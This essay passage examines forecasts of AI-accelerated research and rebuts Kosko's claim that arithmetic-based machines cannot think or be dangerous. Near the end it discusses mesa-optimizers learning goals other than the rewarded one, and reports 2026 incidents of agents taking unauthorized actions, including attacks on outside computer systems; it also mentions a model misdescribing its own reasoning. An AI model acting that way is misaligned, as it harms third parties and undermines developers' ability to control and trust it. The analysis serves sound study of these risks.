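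None of these figures measures how many new algorithms the models have produced. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Lines of code measure volume rather than progress, and OpenAI's figure covers only what the company spends on AI assistance. In companies' own tests, models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

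Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helps research enough for progress to speed up without more researchers or compute. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that raising the score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and that finding those algorithms takes about 15% more research effort. Progress would speed up if each extra point made research more than 15% more productive, because that gain would exceed the added effort needed for the next point.

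Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold productivity gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. With METR's smaller gains, it would be 2 to 4% per point. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

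The calculation is rough because it treats better algorithms and extra compute as interchangeable, which scale dependence contradicts, and assumes that research effort has grown about as fast as algorithmic efficiency. If research effort has grown faster, each improvement takes more work and the threshold is higher. But the benefit per point seems to be increasing, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop could sustain itself soon. Forecasts also differ. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%.

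Even a strong feedback loop might not lead to fundamentally new methods. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources. An automated test can show within minutes whether code runs faster, but testing a new architecture properly may require a large training run. Suppose half the cost of training comes from parts that AI can improve and half from parts that it can't. Making the first half ten times as efficient reduces the total cost by 45%, and eliminating its cost entirely reduces the total by only 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, and the result would be much the same algorithms running more efficiently.

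Forethought is more optimistic about invention. It expects that once AI matches human researchers, it will find techniques as important as mixture of experts, and probably some as important as the transformer. But Forethought also describes an obstacle, the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer well because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A newly invented method would have no such literature, and models still need many more examples than people do to learn a new idea. Developers could have AI systems write the missing material, at some expense. If they instead avoided promising new techniques, automated research would keep future machines closer to the transformer than human researchers might have.

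## Does it follow that such machines cannot think or be dangerous?

Kosko concludes from his account of how machines learn that they don't think and probably won't take over the world. He gives each conclusion only a sentence or two, so some steps need filling in.

His argument about thinking seems to go like this:

1. "At no one step or sweep does any intelligence or thought occur", as Kosko writes about training.
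2. Training consists of nothing but such steps.
3. Therefore, the trained machine doesn't think.

His argument about takeover is shorter:

1. The algorithms consist mainly of additions and multiplications.
2. Therefore, they are unlikely to wake up suddenly and take over the world.

The premises are close to the truth, but neither conclusion follows from them.

### Can a whole think if none of its parts do?

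Reasoning from the parts to the whole works for some properties but not others. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of light bricks can be heavy. Roughly, a neuron adds up the signals that reach it and fires if the total is high enough. No single firing is a thought, so Kosko's argument would wrongly imply that people don't think.

Others who answered the same Edge question saw thinking as something systems do. Hidalgo (2015), in *Machines Don't Think, But Neither Do People*, calls it a property of systems that no single machine or person has. Dyson (2015), in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, denies that any single deterministic machine will think as we do, but considers non-deterministic networks of such machines a different question. He says there is at least one proof that such networks can learn to think, presumably meaning the brain.

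Kosko could reply that artificial networks differ from brains in ways that matter. He points out that training doesn't change a parameter the way a real synapse learns. He compares training to a person choosing each action by its tiny effect on the interest rate of a ten-year US bond. This is a fair picture of backpropagation, but his argument would then depend on the difference between brains and networks, and he would have to explain why only something that learns like a brain can think.

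### A blind climber that produced minds

Kosko also infers what a machine can do from how it was made, but an aircraft can fly even though no step in building it involves flying.

Natural selection is a closer comparison because it resembles hill climbing. Random mutations change organisms slightly, and changes that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common. This process produced human brains without foresight or thought, so an unthinking process can produce something that thinks.

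The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too, and fairly soon. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out a gap in this argument. Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who wonders how easily it evolves must live on one of those planets, so they will always find that evolution succeeded there. Evolution's success on Earth therefore doesn't directly tell us whether intelligence is easy to evolve.

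How serious this problem is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under one common assumption, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. This strongly favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily, but the argument relies on almost no biological evidence, which some people find suspicious. Under the main alternatives, we have to examine the details of evolutionary history, such as which abilities evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom found that these details rule out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve. They conclude that evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

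Kosko's argument still fails despite this caution, because one example is enough to show that a mindless process can produce a mind, even if it took a lot of luck. But the example doesn't show that gradient descent will do the same.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for every second of its life. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need

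10²⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

Their full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Over the year, 10³⁷ operations per second add up to about 3 × 10⁴⁴, which is 19 to 20 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10²⁵ used to pretrain DeepSeek's largest model. An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, since a lot of natural selection acted on things like immune systems, and mutations that are always lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

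Language models also have an advantage over evolution, because they learn from text written by people who could already think. This saves an enormous amount of searching but makes it harder to tell what the models' behaviour shows about them.

### Does the procedure matter?

A better argument for Kosko's conclusion starts from the procedure that produces the answers. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One problem is that people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords such as "father" and giving a stock reply. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

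In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block therefore considers a stricter standard that doesn't depend on a judge. By this standard, a system counts as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He then describes a machine that meets this standard for a conversation of limited length, such as an hour, without being intelligent.

Suppose programmers could list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies all make sense, and store the list in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that starts with that remark and types the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on. Its replies would be as good as the programmers could make them, but the machine would only look them up. Block concludes that intelligence depends on the information processing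 behind the behaviour, a view he calls psychologism.

Block makes a similar point in a later chapter, which is included in the course materials for MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015). For example, he says the same series of movements can be a throw if it has one mental cause and a dance to get rid of ants if it has another.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects the lesson that Block draws from the table. He agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour and has nothing to do with its internal processes. He compares it to a man who recites romantic poetry to a woman while someone else whispers him the lines.

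Even if Block is right, his argument excludes only some procedures. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write academic papers just as we do, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". An unfamiliar way of learning is therefore not enough to disqualify a network. We have also seen that a trained network is too small to be a table of conversations, and that some networks contain procedures for calculating their answers. To use Block's argument, Kosko would have to show that a network's procedure is more like the table than like the Martians' minds. Pointing out that it adds and multiplies isn't enough, because a computer that only adds and multiplies could run either kind of procedure.

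### Is it just matrix multiplication?

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways of arguing that language models don't have minds. One is to point to their mistakes. In an old riddle, for example, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the boy's surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some language models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died, which suggests that they recognised the riddle but didn't read it properly.

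But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although Noah built the Ark, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. Other failures are more like problems of perception. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that abilities come in degrees, even among people, so failing one task doesn't show that a model has none of the ability. This is a reasonable reply to arguments from single mistakes, but if a model fails most variations of a task, we still have good reason to doubt that it has the ability.

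The other argument, which is closer to Kosko's, explains a model's behaviour by how it works or how developers trained it. If a model is just multiplying matrices or predicting the next token, there seems to be no need to say that it believes or understands anything. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, this argument works only if the technical explanation competes with the mental one and is better.

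They doubt that the two explanations usually compete. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing their neurons or by saying they were thirsty, and most people accept both. Predicting the next token also doesn't exclude reasoning, because some tokens are hard to predict without it, such as the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…"

The technical explanation may not be better either, because it fits anything a model could do. Suppose a model passes a test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model has to say where Sally will look. If we say the model passed because it can keep track of what other people believe, we can predict that it will pass other tests of the same ability, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Saying that it multiplied some matrices doesn't give us a prediction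 like this, because it would have been just as true if the model had failed.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff call this way of dismissing models "Justaism". They object that people who say a model is "just" something simple often don't specify which critical ability it lacks. Kosko's essay, for example, never specifies what thinking would require beyond sums.

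Some critics say that language models lack rationality. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang, who claim that if language models think, they are rational, in the sense that most of their inferences are correct. But they say that any beliefs the models start from would be about patterns in words. Suppose a model infers that rain makes things wet because "wet" often appears near "rain". This is a bad inference, because it draws a conclusion about the weather from a premise about English. Stoljar and Zhang allow that a model could, at best, draw correct conclusions about tokens. Their argument is weak because it assumes that a system trained on symbols can represent only facts about symbols. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it kept track of the discs on the board.

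### The problem of imitation

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on human descriptions of experience is plausibly a complete explanation of why a model can say it is in pain, and that this explanation does compete with the claim that the model feels pain. They therefore defend only what they call modest inflationism, the view that people may attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to a model if it satisfies some plausible and undemanding account of them, but should be much more careful about attributing consciousness.

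*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains why imitation is a serious problem for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. When an animal behaves as if it is in pain, we don't suppose that it learned to do so by copying other animals. But a language model describes pain because it was trained to reproduce what people write. The paper uses Henry Shevlin's term for such systems, "anthropomimetic". Behaviour can never prove that anyone is conscious, but it is weaker evidence when developers have trained a system to produce that behaviour. The paper recommends also examining the computations inside the system.

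This is the best reply to anyone who extends the conclusions of *Deflating Deflationism* to experience, but it is less convincing about abilities. A model could imitate a report of pain perfectly without feeling anything, but a model that imitates a mathematician by proving a new theorem has still proved it. A model's descriptions of its own reasoning fall somewhere in between. For example, Claude gave the right answer to 36 + 59 but then described the method taught in school, which it hadn't used.

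Whether a model that proves theorems also thinks depends partly on what we mean by thinking. Chalmers calls the beliefs we attribute to a system based on its behaviour "quasi-beliefs", and leaves open whether they are real beliefs. Modest inflationism is similarly limited, since it lets us say that a model has beliefs only if we make clear that we mean beliefs in an undemanding sense. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which more tests of the models may not resolve.

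Kosko is probably right that the face recogniser of 2015 didn't think. But his argument would apply equally to any machine that runs on arithmetic, including one perfectly simulating a human brain, so we can't use it to determine which machines think.

### Danger doesn't require thought

Kosko's argument about takeover also rests on the assumption that a machine would have to become conscious before it could do serious harm. But harm depends on what a system does. A computer worm can shut down a hospital's records system without thinking, and a chess program doesn't need to be conscious to beat everyone who plays against it. A system that can find effective ways to get something done and has access to the necessary tools can do serious harm whether or not it has experiences.

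Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave a stronger reason for calm in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a 2016 interview in Scientific American. He called fears of a takeover "completely overblown" because the systems of the time were "narrow savants", each good at one small thing. No program, he said, could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it as a ten-year-old can. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for software that could take an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams took part, and none scored above 60% even on the multiple-choice questions.

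Arguments about what machines can do are better than arguments about the arithmetic they use because we can check them, but they need regular updating. Language models now routinely answer questions about whole books, and a single model can do many different jobs. Etzioni thought existential risks were decades or even centuries away, but he agreed that AI could possibly destroy humanity in the very long run, so unlike Kosko, he didn't rely on a permanent limit on what such machines could do. He also proposed building "AI guardians", programs that would check whether other AI systems were behaving legally and ethically.

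### What training rewards and what the system pursues

Even a complete description of the training process may not tell us what the trained system will try to do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is *optimized* for from what it *optimizes*. A designer optimizes a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't trying to achieve anything. Similarly, training selects an ordinary image classifier for making few mistakes, but the classifier doesn't look for ways to make fewer.

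A network could also learn to search for plans that score well on some internal measure. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below", because it does its own optimizing underneath the training process. The term is unrelated to Minsky's mesas. Programmers write the objective that training rewards, but they would not write the one that the network uses to choose its actions.

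Their example is a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. The program could learn to look for doors or for red things. As long as nothing else in the mazes is red, both goals earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either one. Suppose the program is then put in a maze with a blue door and a red chair. If it learned to look for red things, it will still navigate skilfully, but it will go to the chair instead of the door, which was the intended goal.

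More training in the same mazes wouldn't reveal the difference, since the program already earns a perfect reward. After training, the program's behavior depends on the goal it learned and no longer on the reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the learned goal match the rewarded one the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem, in their terms, is to reward what the programmers really want. The model that produced meaningless symbols of the right length is an example of the outer problem, because its score depended only on length.

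The paper also draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people pursue many other things, and some decide not to have children. The paper warns that this is only an analogy and wouldn't survive close scrutiny. It also says that the conditions under which training produces a mesa-optimizer are very poorly understood. Its argument therefore shows that the goal a system learns can differ from the goal it was trained for, but not how often or by how much. This still undermines Kosko's argument, because we can't tell which goal a system learned just from knowing that it was trained by hill climbing.

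In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents took unauthorized actions, including attacks on other organizations' computer systems. These incidents show that systems built from additions and multiplications can do harm against their developers' wishes. They don't show that the agents were seeking power, or even that they had learned a goal different from what training rewarded. An agent trying only to get a high score on its current task might break into the same computer as one with more ambitious plans. A takeover would also require far more than a break-in, because the system would have to stay in control while people tried to stop it.
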